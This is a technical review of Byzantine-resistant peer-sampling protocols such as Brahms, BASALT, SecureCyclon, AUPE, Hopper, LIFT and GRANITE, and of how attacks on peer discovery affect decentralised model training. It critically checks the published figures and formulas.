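An attacker can get its own nodes chosen as neighbours more often, before sending any models, by distorting honest nodes' views (the lists from which they draw neighbours). Researchers have studied this mainly for blockchains and for systems that spread messages through large networks. Most of their evidence comes from mathematical analysis and simulation.

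### How a view fills with Byzantine entries

In the studies below, a view holds between 20 and 200 identifiers, each with a network address. *Brahms* (Bortnikov, Gurevich and colleagues, 2009) describes two ways to spread identifiers. In a push, a node sends its own identifier, unasked, to a node in its view. In a pull, it asks a node in its view for a copy of that node's view. Pushes introduce new nodes, and pulls spread identifiers that other nodes already hold. Nodes may use both even if they exchange models only by pulling, because these messages carry identifiers, not models.

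An attacker can abuse both by flooding honest nodes with pushes of Byzantine identifiers and answering every pull with a list that contains only these. If nodes refresh their views only by pulling, false answers alone can fill those views with Byzantine identifiers. Suppose that 10% of the network is Byzantine, as are two of the 20 entries in an honest node's view. After a round of pulls, an entry is honest only if an honest node supplied it and the identifier itself is honest. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. In the next round it is 0.81 × 0.81, and it is squared again in each round after that.

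| Round | Byzantine entries out of 20, pulls only | Byzantine entries out of 20, Brahms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 16.3 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 19.3 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 20.0 | 5.4 |

The last column uses a formula explained below.

In *SecureCyclon*, Antonov and Voulgaris (2023) distinguish two attacks. In a hub attack, the attacker tries to get as many links as possible from all honest nodes. If its nodes then leave together, the network breaks into pieces. In an eclipse attack, the attacker tries to get all the links of one chosen victim. A defence against one attack does not automatically stop the other, because an attacker can hold most of the links in a network without isolating any node, or isolate one node without changing the average view much.

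In tests, a hub attack took over Cyclon, a popular protocol in which nodes swap links. In each round, a Cyclon node removes the oldest link from its view and contacts the peer that link points to. It sends that peer a fresh link to itself and a few other links from its view, and receives the same number back. In a network of 1,000 nodes with views of 20, 20 malicious nodes offered only links to one another, and soon every link pointed to one of them. In a network of 10,000 nodes with views of 50, 50 malicious nodes (0.5% of the network) were enough. Larger networks are not safer, because the attacker needs only enough identifiers to fill a view.

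An eclipse attack by flooding reinforces itself. Once a victim's view contains only Byzantine nodes, it sends all its pushes to them, so it disappears from honest nodes' views and stops receiving honest pushes. A study of Bitcoin, discussed below, examined eclipse attacks on a live network.

### Limited pushes and a memory for rare identifiers

Brahms, first presented in 2008, combines four defences:

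1. Every push costs its sender something, such as the work of solving a small puzzle, so Byzantine nodes can send only a limited share of all pushes.
2. A node that receives more pushes than expected in a round does not update its view in that round.
3. A new view takes a fixed share α of its entries from pushes, a share β from pulls and a share γ from a list of history samples, so no single source can fill it.
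4. The history samples correct for identifiers that arrive too often.

To collect history samples, a node gives each place in the list its own random hash function, which turns any identifier into an apparently random number. Each place keeps the identifier with the lowest number so far, a technique called min-wise hashing. An identifier produces the same number every time it arrives, so one that arrives 1,000 times is no more likely to be kept than one that arrives once. Nodes also check periodically that the sampled peers still answer. Bortnikov and colleagues prove that each sample becomes a uniform random draw from all nodes if nodes stop joining and leaving and the honest nodes stay connected.

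The rest of the view stays biased. Let x be the Byzantine share of honest nodes' views, f the Byzantine share of the network and p the share of all pushes that Byzantine nodes send. Bortnikov and colleagues show that the expected share in the next round is

α · p/(p + (1 − p)(1 − x)) + β · (1 − (1 − x)²) + γf.

The first term grows with x because honest nodes waste a share x of their pushes on Byzantine nodes. The second is the pull calculation from the example above. The third assumes that the history samples are already uniform.

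The last column of the table uses this formula with f and p at 10%, α and β at 0.45 and γ at 0.1. The view settles at about 6.1 Byzantine entries, or 30%, which is three times the attackers' share of the network. With 20% Byzantine nodes it settles at 52%, and with 30% at 71%. Without history samples, and with equal pushes and pulls, views end up containing only Byzantine entries once Byzantine nodes send more than a third of all pushes.

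Brahms aims mainly to prevent isolation. Bortnikov and colleagues analyse an attack on a newcomer with an empty history in a network of 1,000 nodes, where Byzantine nodes send 20% of all pushes. Without history samples, a newcomer with a view of 20 loses its last honest link after about ten rounds on average. Its samples therefore have to become reliable sooner than that. If it has h honest nodes to discover and has received Λ honest identifiers, counting repeats, the chance that at least one of its ℓ samples is permanently honest is at least

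1 − ((1 − f) · e^(−ρΛ/h) + f)^ℓ.

Here ρ accounts for repeats in the stream and is about 0.4 in simulations. With 800 honest nodes, 300 honest identifiers received and 40 samples, the chance is 99%. Larger views give nodes more time and speed up discovery. Bortnikov and colleagues show that a view size proportional to the cube root of the network size is enough.

Avoiding isolation is not enough for learning. A node whose view contains one honest peer and 19 Byzantine ones is still connected, but if it draws its neighbours uniformly at random from that view, the attacker will control the median in nearly every round.

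Later simulations also found much more bias than the formula predicts. *RAPTEE*, by Pigaglio, Bruneau-Queyreix and colleagues (2022), reports views that were 81% Byzantine when 18% of nodes were Byzantine. With their settings (α and β at 0.4, γ at 0.2) and p equal to f, the formula gives about 40%. *AUPE* reports 77% when 26% of nodes were Byzantine, where the formula gives about 45%. Part of the gap may come from history samples that were not yet uniform. Bortnikov and colleagues' own simulations, with 1,000 nodes, matched the formula closely.

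### A hash for every slot

*BASALT* (Auvolat, Bromberg and colleagues, 2021) applies hashing to the whole view. Each slot has a random seed, and the node ranks every identifier it receives by a hash of the seed and the identifier. The slot holds the identifier with the lowest rank so far. Sending an identifier again doesn't improve its rank, and an attacker can't pick identifiers that will rank lowest because it doesn't know the seeds.

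Flooding still helps an attacker at the start. Each slot in a node's view holds a Byzantine identifier with probability b/(b + c), where b and c are the numbers of distinct Byzantine and honest identifiers the node has seen. Suppose a network has 1,000 nodes, 100 of them Byzantine, and the attackers announce themselves to everyone at once. A node that has discovered only 100 honest nodes has a view that is on average 50% Byzantine. The share falls to 10% once the node has discovered all 900 honest nodes.

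To speed up discovery, a BASALT node counts how often each peer in its view also appears in lists from others, and contacts the peers with the lowest counts first. Attackers who advertise themselves heavily therefore receive fewer requests. The node also hands out some entries as fresh samples from time to time and gives their slots new seeds, so its view keeps changing.

Auvolat and colleagues report that, in theory and in simulation, the Byzantine share of BASALT's samples stays very close to the best possible value in networks of 1,000 and 10,000 nodes with Byzantine shares of 10% and 30%. BASALT did much worse in the simulations in *AUPE*. With 10,000 nodes and views of 160, its views were more than 90% Byzantine once the attackers held over 24% of the network. Those simulations renewed one seed per round on average. Auvolat and colleagues found that renewing up to half of the seeds at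 once resists attacks better than renewing them one by one, so the schedule may explain some of the difference.

### Links that prove who cheated

SecureCyclon tries to catch attackers rather than dilute their share of links. It turns each link into a signed token. The node that creates a link signs it with a timestamp, and every node that passes it on adds the recipient's public key and signs again. To contact a peer, a node must hand back a link that the peer created, so it can't freely choose whom to contact.

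Two kinds of cheating leave evidence. If a node creates links to itself faster than the protocol allows, the links' timestamps are too close together. If a node passes the same link to two peers, the two copies carry signature chains that branch at that node. Nodes show one another their whole views when they swap links, and keep copies to compare. Any node that holds two conflicting links can prove the offence to the whole network, and honest nodes then refuse all contact with the offender.

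Nodes do not detect every violation, but an attacker has to commit many. When half of the network was malicious, nodes that remembered the last ten links they had used detected only about 5% of copies made from old links. If detections are independent, an attacker that makes 60 such copies still has a 95% chance of being caught at least once.

Antonov and Voulgaris repeated the hub attack that had defeated Cyclon. With 20 malicious nodes out of 1,000, the malicious share of honest nodes' links rose briefly and then fell as the network expelled the attackers. With 400 malicious nodes, the share first rose to between 60% and 90%, depending on how many links nodes swapped at a time, and then fell quickly. But when nodes had views of 20 links, 7% of the links stayed malicious if nodes swapped eight at a time, and 30% if they swapped ten. Antonov and Voulgaris attribute this to honest nodes that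 the attackers had already eclipsed, which the proofs could no longer reach. Swapping three links at a time avoided the problem even when half the nodes were malicious.

Each exchange sends about 10.5 kilobytes in each direction, which is little for a network that trains models, since a model with a million parameters takes up about 4 megabytes. But the evidence covers only how nodes handle links. A Byzantine node that follows these rules keeps its fair share of places in honest nodes' views and can still send those nodes any model.

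### A few trusted machines

RAPTEE adds trusted nodes to Brahms. These nodes run inside Intel's SGX, a protected area of a processor that can prove to others which program it is running. They share a secret key that lets them recognise one another without revealing themselves to anyone else. When two trusted nodes meet, they swap half of their views. When a trusted node pulls identifiers from an untrusted node, it ignores between 20% and 80% of them, and more if it has met few trusted nodes in that round.

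Pigaglio and colleagues emulated 10,000 nodes with views of 200 for 200 rounds. The Byzantine nodes spread their pushes evenly over all honest nodes and answered pulls with Byzantine identifiers only. Bortnikov and colleagues had proved that spreading pushes evenly, which they call a balanced attack, raises the Byzantine share of all views the most in any one round. With 10% Byzantine nodes, making 1% of the network trusted reduced the number of Byzantine identifiers in honest views by up to 17% compared with Brahms. This reduction is relative, so a view that was 50% Byzantine would still be about 41% Byzantine. Making half of the network trusted raised the reduction only to 25%.

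Views took about 10% more rounds to settle, and nodes took 12% more to discover the network, although the paper later gives 15 to 20% for both. Each operation needed 17 to 22% more processor cycles on a trusted node.

An attacker can buy the same hardware. Pigaglio and colleagues tested this by adding trusted nodes whose views the attacker had already filled with Byzantine identifiers. With 1% trusted nodes and few Byzantine ones, the added nodes did little harm and sometimes helped, because the hardware forced them to run the correct program. In a learning system, however, the hardware would guarantee only that the peer-sampling program runs correctly. The owner could still train on corrupted data, so a node that counts as trusted in RAPTEE could be a poisoned node in a learning network.

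### Counting identifiers to remove bias

AUPE, which also builds on Brahms, counters attackers whose identifiers appear often by favouring rarer ones. Each node counts how often it has received each identifier since the start, and keeps a small memory from which it fills the push and pull parts of its view. An arriving identifier enters the memory with a probability equal to the lowest count of any identifier divided by its own count. If the rarest identifier has arrived five times and another has arrived 50 times, the frequent one enters with a probability of 10%.

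*AUPE* compares the method with Brahms and BASALT under a balanced attack on 10,000 nodes with views of 160. With 26% Byzantine nodes, views under AUPE were 46% Byzantine after 200 rounds, compared with 77% under Brahms and more than 90% under BASALT. Counting did better than the alternatives in this test, but the attackers' share of the views was still nearly twice their share of the network. With more than 32% Byzantine nodes, views under AUPE became about 80% Byzantine.

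The paper's figures for the parts of the view do not fit these totals. The push and pull parts were 31% and 30% Byzantine under AUPE, and 92% and 96% under Brahms. Each view has three equal parts, so to match the totals, the history part would have to be 77% Byzantine under AUPE and only 43% under Brahms, yet the paper claims that AUPE improved this part too.

Nodes with SGX can make the counts more accurate by averaging them with one another. When 30% of nodes were Byzantine, this reduced the number of Byzantine identifiers by 20% relative to Brahms if 10% of the nodes were trusted, and by 34% if 30% were. In an idealised version, where all trusted nodes share one table, views stayed close to the fair share until Byzantine nodes made up more than 40% of the network.

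### Behaving well for 10,000 rounds

The counts have a weakness that Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Reveillere (2026), in *Hopper*, exploit with a delayed balanced attack. Byzantine nodes follow the protocol for 10,000 rounds, which gives them the same counts as everybody else, and only then begin to flood. If every identifier has a count of about c when the attack starts, an honest identifier then arrives λ times per round, and a Byzantine one arrives γ times as often, the ratio of their counts after Δ more rounds is about

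(c + γλΔ) / (c + λΔ).

As long as c is large, this ratio stays close to 1 and the node treats both identifiers alike.

In the simulations, each node had received about 200,000 identifiers from a network of 1,000 nodes by the time the attack started, so c is about 200. Suppose that 20% of the nodes are Byzantine and that their identifiers then arrive ten times as often as honest ones, making up 71% of all arrivals. At 20 arrivals per round, the count after 100 rounds is about 201 for an honest identifier and 207 for a Byzantine one. After 1,000 rounds the counts are 207 and 271, and the memory would still be about 66% Byzantine. If the node had started counting when the attack began, the ratio of Byzantine to honest counts would be 10 immediately, and the memory would hold the fair share of 20% Byzantine identifiers. The counts are exact in both cases, so more accurate counting would not fix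 the problem.

The simulation confirmed this. With 20% Byzantine nodes and views of 20 peers, the Byzantine share of honest nodes' views under AUPE jumped from 20% to about 68%. It remained above 20% for the next 10,000 rounds, or about a week if each round lasts a minute.

Hopper stores approximate counts in a small fixed space and halves them all whenever the space fills up. This shrinks the head start from the quiet period while roughly preserving the ratios between counts. Hopper-D, the version that does this, settled within a few hundred rounds of the attack. The share of Byzantine identifiers in its views then matched the attackers' share of the network when that was 10%, but was 26%, 47% and 70% when attackers held 20%, 30% and 40%. It used 500 bytes per node, an eighth of what exact counters need. Letting trusted nodes combine their counts reduced the peak after the attack by 1.5%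 to 38%, but later changed the result by only −5.3% to 9.7%.

Forgetting may also help an attacker that alternates between quiet periods and short floods, since the counts even out during each quiet period. Mukam and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to later work.

The delayed attack requires a network that runs for a long time. El Mrini and colleagues' training runs lasted 200 to 2,000 rounds, so if nodes refreshed their views once per training round, an attacker could not wait 10,000 rounds. The attacker could wait that long if the peer-sampling network existed before training began, or if nodes refreshed their views many times between training rounds.

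### Protocols that create hubs on purpose

In a protocol called Elevator, each node asks its neighbours for their lists, counts the identifiers and puts the most frequent ones at the head of its own list. Soon all nodes agree on the same few hubs, which can pass a message to the whole network. In *LIFT*, Legheraba, Rachdi and colleagues (2026) point out that a learning system called HEAL uses these hubs to combine models, so a captured hub could send a crafted model to everyone.

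In a simulation of 1,000 nodes with lists of length 20, the ten hubs emerged within four rounds when there was no attack. When 5% of the nodes were Byzantine and each promoted only itself, they held 0.95 of the ten hubs on average. When the same number promoted one another, they held all ten. The takeover began at about 2% Byzantine nodes, or 20 nodes, which matches the length of a list, as in the hub attack on Cyclon.

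The countermeasure, LIFT, runs Elevator for 100 rounds and then replaces every hub. All nodes seed the same random number generator with the identifiers of the ten current hubs, so they all draw the same ten new hubs without communicating.

| Byzantine share of nodes | Hubs left by the end | Byzantine hubs | Byzantine share of hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.58 | 0.34 | 4% |
| 10% | 7.82 | 3.19 | 41% |
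| 15% | 6.71 | 4.21 | 63% |

These are averages over 100 simulations. LIFT worked well against 5% Byzantine nodes. Legheraba and colleagues also consider the result at 10% acceptable because most hubs were honest, although the attackers held four times their fair share of hub positions. The replacement happens only once, and Byzantine nodes gradually regained hub positions afterwards.

An attacker could also manipulate the draw. According to the abstract, the protocol uses cryptographically secure random numbers, but the implementation used Java's default generator. Even a secure generator would be predictable here, because everyone knows the seed. An attacker that holds all ten hubs could choose which of its nodes fill them. With 50 Byzantine nodes, there are about ten billion possible sets, and about one in 480,000 of these would by chance produce at least six Byzantine hubs in the new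 draw. The attacker could search for such a set in advance. Legheraba and colleagues did not test this attack.

### Sybil identities and a comparison of the protocols

All of these protocols except BASALT rely on something outside the protocol to stop an attacker from inventing identities. Bortnikov and colleagues assume that each node has only one identifier, which a certification authority could ensure. The RAPTEE, AUPE and Hopper papers rule out Sybil attacks by citing Brahms, specifically its limit on how fast a node can send messages. But a limit on pushes does not stop an attacker from listing invented identifiers in its answers to pulls. Min-wise hashing does not protect against these either, because it gives every distinct identifier an equal chance of being sampled. If 100 Byzantine nodes in a network of 1,000 could invent and answer for 900 more identifiers, the Byzantine share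 of the history samples would tend towards 53% instead of 10%.

SecureCyclon assumes that identifiers are hard to obtain, because otherwise an expelled node could return under a new one. LIFT assumes that the network assigns identifiers at random and that the set of participants never changes.

BASALT identifies nodes by their internet addresses and tries to limit what an attacker gains from holding many of them. Its ranking favours peers with varied address prefixes, the leading parts that neighbouring addresses share. Auvolat and colleagues consider an attacker that controls a large internet provider with about 100 million addresses in 5,700 blocks. In a network with 10,000 honest nodes, uniform sampling would make almost every selected peer Byzantine. If nodes instead picked a block first and then an address within it, and each honest node had a block to itself, the attacker's share would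 be about 36%. The method helps less against a botnet, a collection of hijacked computers, because its addresses are spread over many blocks.

The table below lists one result per protocol. Only the first three rows can be compared directly, because they come from the same simulation.

| Protocol | Nodes, view size | Byzantine nodes | Byzantine share of honest views | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
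| Brahms | 10,000, 160 | 26% | 77% | a price on every push |
| BASALT | 10,000, 160 | 26% | over 90% | time to discover honest nodes |
| AUPE, no trusted nodes | 10,000, 160 | 26% | 46% | one counter per identifier |
| RAPTEE, 1% trusted | 10,000, 200 | 10% | up to 17% less than Brahms | special hardware, 10–20% more rounds |
| SecureCyclon | 1,000, 20 | 40% | 60–90% at the peak, then falling | 10.5 KB each way per exchange |
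| Hopper-D, delayed attack | 1,000, 20 | 20% | 26% | 500 bytes of counters |
| LIFT | 1,000, 20 | 10% | 41% of hubs | fewer hubs, a simultaneous switch |

### What a cleaner view means for a model

None of these studies trained a model. Mukam and colleagues name the effect of cleaner views on applications as an open question. Belal and colleagues are an exception in this field, and their training experiments with their own sampler and BASALT appear below.

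The Byzantine share of a node's view is hard to interpret on its own, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a node draws 15 neighbours from its view and combines their models with its own, as in the 100-node example for RPEL, El Mrini and colleagues' pull-based method. If 77% of the view is Byzantine, as under Brahms in the table, at least half of the 16 models would be bad in 99% of rounds. At 46%, as under AUPE, this would happen in 38% of rounds, and at the fair share of 26%, in about 2%. AUPE makes the views much cleaner than Brahms does, but no robust rule could protect a node that lacks an honest majority in 38% of rounds.

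The draws also need to be fresh, but entries in these views can last many rounds. A link in Cyclon survives about as many rounds as the view has entries. In BASALT, with 160 slots and one new seed per round, a seed lasts 160 rounds. A node that happens to get a bad view may therefore keep it for most of a short training run, much as it would on a fixed graph.

Averages over time hide another danger, because a model can stay damaged after the view has recovered. If a view were 90% Byzantine for 20 rounds and clean for the next 980, its average would be only 1.8%, but the attackers would almost certainly control the node's model in each of the 20 bad rounds. SecureCyclon's peak of 60 to 90% therefore matters more for learning than the low level that follows. Mukam and colleagues start their averages 1,000 rounds after the attack begins, which leaves out the peak. Hopper-D recovers in a few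 hundred rounds, which is short for a network that runs for months but could be the whole of a short training run.

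## Training experiments with attacks on both peer discovery and models

GRANITE, which Belal and colleagues first released in April 2025, combines a sampler that remembers which identifiers a node has met with a threshold that sets how many received models the node should distrust in each round. They trained models while Byzantine nodes both flooded the peer-sampling protocol and sent crafted parameters, so their experiments show how a spike of Byzantine entries in a node's view affects its model.

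### Why a short spike is enough

Earlier samplers were built to deliver messages. If an attacker fills 90% of all view entries for one round, a node with 20 entries still has an 88% chance of holding at least one honest peer. A node that holds none can still get the message a few rounds later.

In the same round, a learning node receives 18 bad models on average. The damage outlasts the spike because the node sends its ruined model to honest neighbours, which average it into their own. Belal and colleagues call this a domino effect. They argue that learning systems need a limit on the Byzantine share of views in every round, and that the guarantee of eventual connectivity offered by samplers such as BASALT and Brahms is too weak.

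### A sampler with a memory

When BASALT renews a slot's seed, it refills the slot from the identifiers the node holds or receives at that moment, most of which are Byzantine during a flood. GRANITE's history-aware sampler also renews seeds, but it can refill the slot from the node's whole history. The more honest identifiers the history contains, the less likely the slot is to hold a Byzantine one.

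How fast the history fills determines how long the danger lasts. Let h be the number of honest nodes, C(t) the number of different honest identifiers that a node knows in round t, and α the number of honest identifiers that reach it per round, counting repeats. An arriving honest identifier is new to the node with probability (h − C)/h, so

dC/dt = α · (h − C)/h.

The solution is

C(t) = h − (h − C(0)) · e^(−αt/h).

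The number of honest nodes still missing from the history shrinks by the same proportion in each round. For the worst case, Belal and colleagues assume that the node has known all m Byzantine identifiers from the start. The expected Byzantine share of its view is then at most

P(t) = m/(m + C(t)),

which falls towards the fair share, m/(m + h).

The equation is based on every arriving honest identifier being a random draw from all honest nodes. In practice, neighbours' lists overlap, so some identifiers arrive more than once. The Brahms analysis has the same exponential with an extra factor for these repeats, which was about 0.4 in simulations. With 270 honest nodes, 27 of them known at the start, and 20 honest identifiers arriving per round, the bound after 20 rounds is 12% without this factor and 18% with a factor of 0.4.

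### From the bound to a filtering threshold

El Mrini and colleagues say that a key difficulty for robust rules is the number of attackers each honest node could face. They calculate this number from a uniform draw over a full list of participants, while GRANITE estimates it from P(t).

A view of v entries contains v · P(t) bad ones on average, but some views contain more. The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on such deviations, says that the chance of (1 + δ) times the average or more is at most exp(−δ²vP/(2 + δ)). A designer picks an acceptable failure probability, solves for δ and sets the threshold to

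b(t) = min((1 + δ) · v · P(t), v − 1).

The cap of v − 1 leaves at least one model to use.

In Belal and colleagues' example, the view has 20 entries and the Byzantine share is 0.1, so the view contains two Byzantine entries on average. The failure probability is 0.001. Solving 2δ²/(2 + δ) = ln 1000 gives δ ≈ 4.87, so the threshold is 5.87 × 2 ≈ 11.7, rounded up to 12. At a share of 0.3, the same calculation gives 19.2, which the cap reduces to 19, so the node distrusts all but one of its 20 neighbours.

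The table below applies both formulas to 300 nodes, assuming that a node starts with 30 identifiers, of which a fair share is honest, and receives 20 honest identifiers per round. The rate of 20 per round is illustrative and does not come from the experiments.

| Round | Bound on Byzantine share, 10% Byzantine nodes | Threshold | Bound on Byzantine share, 30% Byzantine nodes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
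| 0 | 53% | 19 | 81% | 19 |
| 5 | 23% | 17 | 49% | 19 |
| 10 | 16% | 15 | 40% | 19 |
| 20 | 12% | 13 | 33% | 19 |
| 40 | 10% | 12 | 30% | 19 |

With 30% Byzantine nodes the threshold never adapts, because it starts at the cap and stays there.

The Chernoff bound is also loose. If each entry is Byzantine independently of the others, the exact binomial distribution meets the 0.001 target with thresholds of 7 and 13 instead of 12 and 19. However, the target applies to one node in one round. A run with 270 honest nodes and 100 rounds has 27,000 views, so a failure rate of 0.001 would allow 27 failures. Keeping the chance of any failure in the whole run below 5% requires exact thresholds of 10 and 16, which the Chernoff thresholds still exceed.

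### The experiments

Belal and colleagues simulated 300 nodes for 100 rounds, giving each node a view of 20 peers and making 10% or 30% of the nodes Byzantine. The nodes trained either a small convolutional network on MNIST digits or a fully connected network on Purchase100, a table of shopping records to be sorted into 100 groups.

The attackers used ALIE and the version of Fall of Empires adapted to models. For ALIE, they sent the victim its own model plus a multiple of the honest models' standard deviation. This multiple was also tuned by search.

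In the flooding attack, an honest node sent its view to one random neighbour per round, while a Byzantine node sent 20 Byzantine identifiers to F honest neighbours, where F was 1, 2 or all of them. Byzantine nodes also answered every pull with only Byzantine identifiers. The main comparison used F = 2, at which Byzantine nodes send about 18% of all pushed identifiers when they make up 10% of the network, and 46% when they make up 30%.

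The comparison system was BASALT, in which nodes pulled models from the peers in their views. Both systems combined models using Gaucher and colleagues' clipped summation rule (CS₊). The experiments tested BASALT with three fixed thresholds: four times the expected number of bad neighbours, six times the expected number, and 19.

The experiments measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's answers for a class that are right with the share of that class's members it finds. A perfect score is 100%.

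| Attack and Byzantine share | GRANITE | BASALT, 4 or 6 times the expected number | BASALT, threshold 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of Empires, 10% | 93% on MNIST | fails on MNIST, large swings on Purchase100 | 91% on MNIST |
| ALIE, 10% | near the optimum | near the optimum | near the optimum |
| Fall of Empires, 30% | near the optimum | diverges, on MNIST from about round 10 | deteriorates from round 18 on MNIST and round 4 on Purchase100 |
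| ALIE, 30% | near the optimum | diverges from about round 10 | learns slowly, then collapses |

"Optimum" here means the score without any attack. In the last case, the paper reports that BASALT's score on MNIST fell from 67% to 0.1% within 16 rounds. The 0.1% may be a misprint for 0.1, or 10%, which is roughly the accuracy of a classifier that always gives the same digit.

These runs support the argument about spikes. Under Fall of Empires with 10% Byzantine nodes, Belal and colleagues attribute BASALT's failures to brief spikes in which a node's view held more than six times the expected number of attackers. The models recovered between spikes on Purchase100 but never on MNIST, where they suspect that the parameters had grown without limit. A node under RPEL, El Mrini and colleagues' pull-based method, would probably recover from one sample with too many attackers, but only if its model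 was still usable afterwards.

The scores are averages over honest nodes, which could hide a single ruined victim. Belal and colleagues report a consistently low standard deviation between nodes, for example 0.015. One node with a score of zero among 270 would raise the standard deviation to almost 0.06, so a run with 0.015 had no such victim. The standard deviation between nodes does not measure how much results vary between repeated runs.

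### How BASALT lost its honest links

To explain why BASALT collapsed with 30% Byzantine nodes, Belal and colleagues measured the largest group of honest nodes in which a model can travel from any node to any other through honest nodes alone. Both systems kept the honest nodes connected with 10% Byzantine nodes, but with 30%, about 60% of BASALT's honest nodes were outside this group after 40 rounds.

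In a large random network with one-way links, the main group shrinks to 40% of the nodes, which is severe fragmentation, when each node has only about 1.6 honest links. In a view of 20 entries, this means roughly 92% were Byzantine. This agrees with the simulations in *AUPE* but not with those of Auvolat and colleagues, who designed BASALT and found almost no bias.

The settings may explain part of this conflict. Belal and colleagues attribute the late collapse under ALIE to the renewal of seeds, ten at a time. They define the interval between renewals as the view size divided by a rate of 0.25, which is 80 steps. If a step is one round, the first renewal would come after the collapse and could not have caused it. Dividing the ten renewed seeds by the rate instead gives 40 rounds, which fits the timing much better. The result applies to one BASALT configuration with small views, and testing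 other renewal schedules would show whether the weakness is in the protocol or in the settings.

### Separating the sampler from the threshold

Belal and colleagues also ran GRANITE's sampler with fixed thresholds on MNIST with 10% Byzantine nodes. A threshold of 4, twice the expected number of bad neighbours, failed. A threshold of 8 learned slowly at first, then reached about the same score as the adaptive threshold. At 12, the learning curve overlapped the adaptive one completely.

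The overlap may arise because the adaptive threshold settles at 12 when the failure probability is 0.001, which would make the two versions almost the same algorithm after the first rounds. This threshold is calculated from the formula, and the failure probability needs checking because the paper's table of experimental settings does not list it. At 0.01, the formula would give thresholds of 10 and 17 instead of 12 and 19. Another explanation, from Belal and colleagues, is that using more models would help only on harder tasks or with less data per node.

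These runs provide the best evidence for GRANITE's sampler. Under the Fall of Empires attack, with the same data, clipping rule and fixed threshold of 12, nodes learned well with it and failed with BASALT's. The evidence for the adaptive threshold is much weaker, since a fixed one did just as well. With an adaptive threshold, the designer doesn't have to find a good fixed value by trial and error, but must supply the numbers in the formula.

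In the runs with 30% Byzantine nodes, Belal and colleagues attribute BASALT's slow start under ALIE to its threshold of 19, which they say means using only one model per round. By the same calculation, GRANITE also had a threshold of 19 throughout if it ran with a failure probability of 0.001, yet it learned quickly. So either the experiments used a higher failure probability, or the slow start had another cause, such as views that were already mostly Byzantine.

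### Where clipped summation fails

GRANITE also ran with geometric trimming, which drops the b longest differences, and with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. Geometric trimming did well throughout, while the trimmed mean was inadequate against these attacks. Clipped summation matched geometric trimming in most cases, but on Purchase100 under the Fall of Empires attack with 30% Byzantine nodes, only geometric trimming kept a strong score.

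Belal and colleagues suggest that the failure occurs because clipped summation needs larger neighbourhoods, not because of the sampler. The failure is still hard to reconcile with their claim of near-optimal convergence in all settings, because their main comparison with BASALT includes a test with the same data, attack, rule and Byzantine share. The two tests may have used different flooding strengths, since the paper gives F = 2 for the first and no value for the second.

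The two rules also rank in the opposite order to what the proofs would suggest. Gaucher and colleagues guarantee progress for clipped summation when 4b < μ₂, and for geometric trimming only when 8b < μ₂, where μ₂ is the algebraic connectivity of the honest subgraph. Neither guarantee applies here, because a random graph with 14 honest links per node has a μ₂ of about 6.8. That is enough to cover one bad neighbour with clipped summation, but a fair view at 30% contains six.

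### A clipping length that does not exist

More basically, the definition of clipped summation does not cover some of these thresholds. Belal and colleagues clip at the 2b-th longest difference, which a node with 20 neighbours has only if b is at most 10. For b = 12, it would need the 24th longest of 20 differences. The problem does not arise in the example on their slides, which has 2b + 1 neighbours. With 30% Byzantine nodes, the fixed thresholds for BASALT of four and six times the expected number are 24 and 36, more than the number of neighbours.

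Two obvious repairs do not match the results. The first is to set the clipping length to zero. A node would then ignore all its neighbours, so no attacker could make its model diverge, but BASALT's nodes did diverge with these thresholds. The second is to clip at the node's shortest difference. Thresholds of 12 and 19 would then produce identical updates, but on MNIST with 10% Byzantine nodes, BASALT failed with a threshold of 12 and scored 91% with a threshold of 19.

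The simulated nodes therefore probably ran some other rule. Clipping at the b-th longest difference would at least distinguish 12 from 19, but the same proof would not apply to it. Anyone comparing these results with the theory would first need to check which rule the nodes ran, using the code that Belal and colleagues released.

The printed formula for geometric trimming also contains a mistake. It sorts the differences from longest to shortest and keeps the first v − b, which drops the shortest. The accompanying text correctly says that the rule drops the longest.

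### How much the nodes learn from one another

High thresholds make nodes safer but leave them little to learn from. With geometric trimming and b = 19, a node uses only the neighbour model closest to its own. An attacker can get its model selected by sending the node's own model back to it, as in the sandtrap attack. With 30% Byzantine nodes, a fair view of 20 neighbours contains at least one attacker 99.9% of the time, so attackers could stop almost all learning between honest nodes without damaging any models.

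Fall of Empires and ALIE are instead designed to push models in the wrong direction, so the experiments do not cover this attack. The experiments also lack a baseline that would reveal it, because Belal and colleagues compare their scores with the optimum without attackers but not with nodes that train alone. If the nodes divide MNIST's 60,000 training images among themselves, each has about 200, and a network trained on 200 images can recognise many digits. Without scores for nodes that train alone, readers cannot tell how much of GRANITE's 93% came from cooperation.

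It is also unclear how much the data differed between nodes. The parameter of the Dirichlet distribution is 5 in the paper but 0.5 in slides from a September 2025 workshop. The lower value makes the data differ much more between nodes, so honest models are harder to distinguish from bad ones and nodes have more to gain from one another. The slides show the same kind of comparison as the paper, so one of the values may be a typo.

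### The ninefold saving

Belal and colleagues say that GRANITE needs up to nine times fewer messages than theory requires. The figure comes from comparing the 20 neighbours in their experiments with a minimum derived from the proofs for fixed graphs. With 90 Byzantine nodes among 300, all 90 might be neighbours of one honest node. Clipped summation would then have to clip 180 differences, so the node would need at least 181 neighbours, about nine times the 20 used.

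No experiment measured this saving. The only rival tested against GRANITE was BASALT, which also used views of 20 peers, so its nodes pulled the same number of models.

The theoretical side of the comparison is also wrong. For b = 90, Gaucher and colleagues' condition requires μ₂ to be above 360, but μ₂ is only 210 even if all 210 honest nodes are linked to one another, so no number of neighbours is enough for the guarantee at a Byzantine share of 30%. At 10%, the condition requires μ₂ to be above 120, so each node would need at least 120 honest neighbours, whereas Belal and colleagues give a minimum of 60.

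GRANITE prevents attackers from gathering around one node, which a worst-case analysis of a fixed graph has to allow for. Belal and colleagues prove a bound on how many bad models a node is likely to receive, but not on how those models affect training. They leave a proof that training converges under GRANITE to future work.

### What the formulas take for granted

The threshold depends on how many honest and Byzantine nodes exist, how quickly honest identifiers arrive, and how many of them a node knew at the start, none of which the node can observe. Suppose a designer plans for 10% Byzantine nodes and the true share is 30%. The threshold settles at 12, but a fair view has about a 0.13% chance of containing 13 or more bad entries. Over 210 honest nodes and 100 rounds, this would happen about 27 times.

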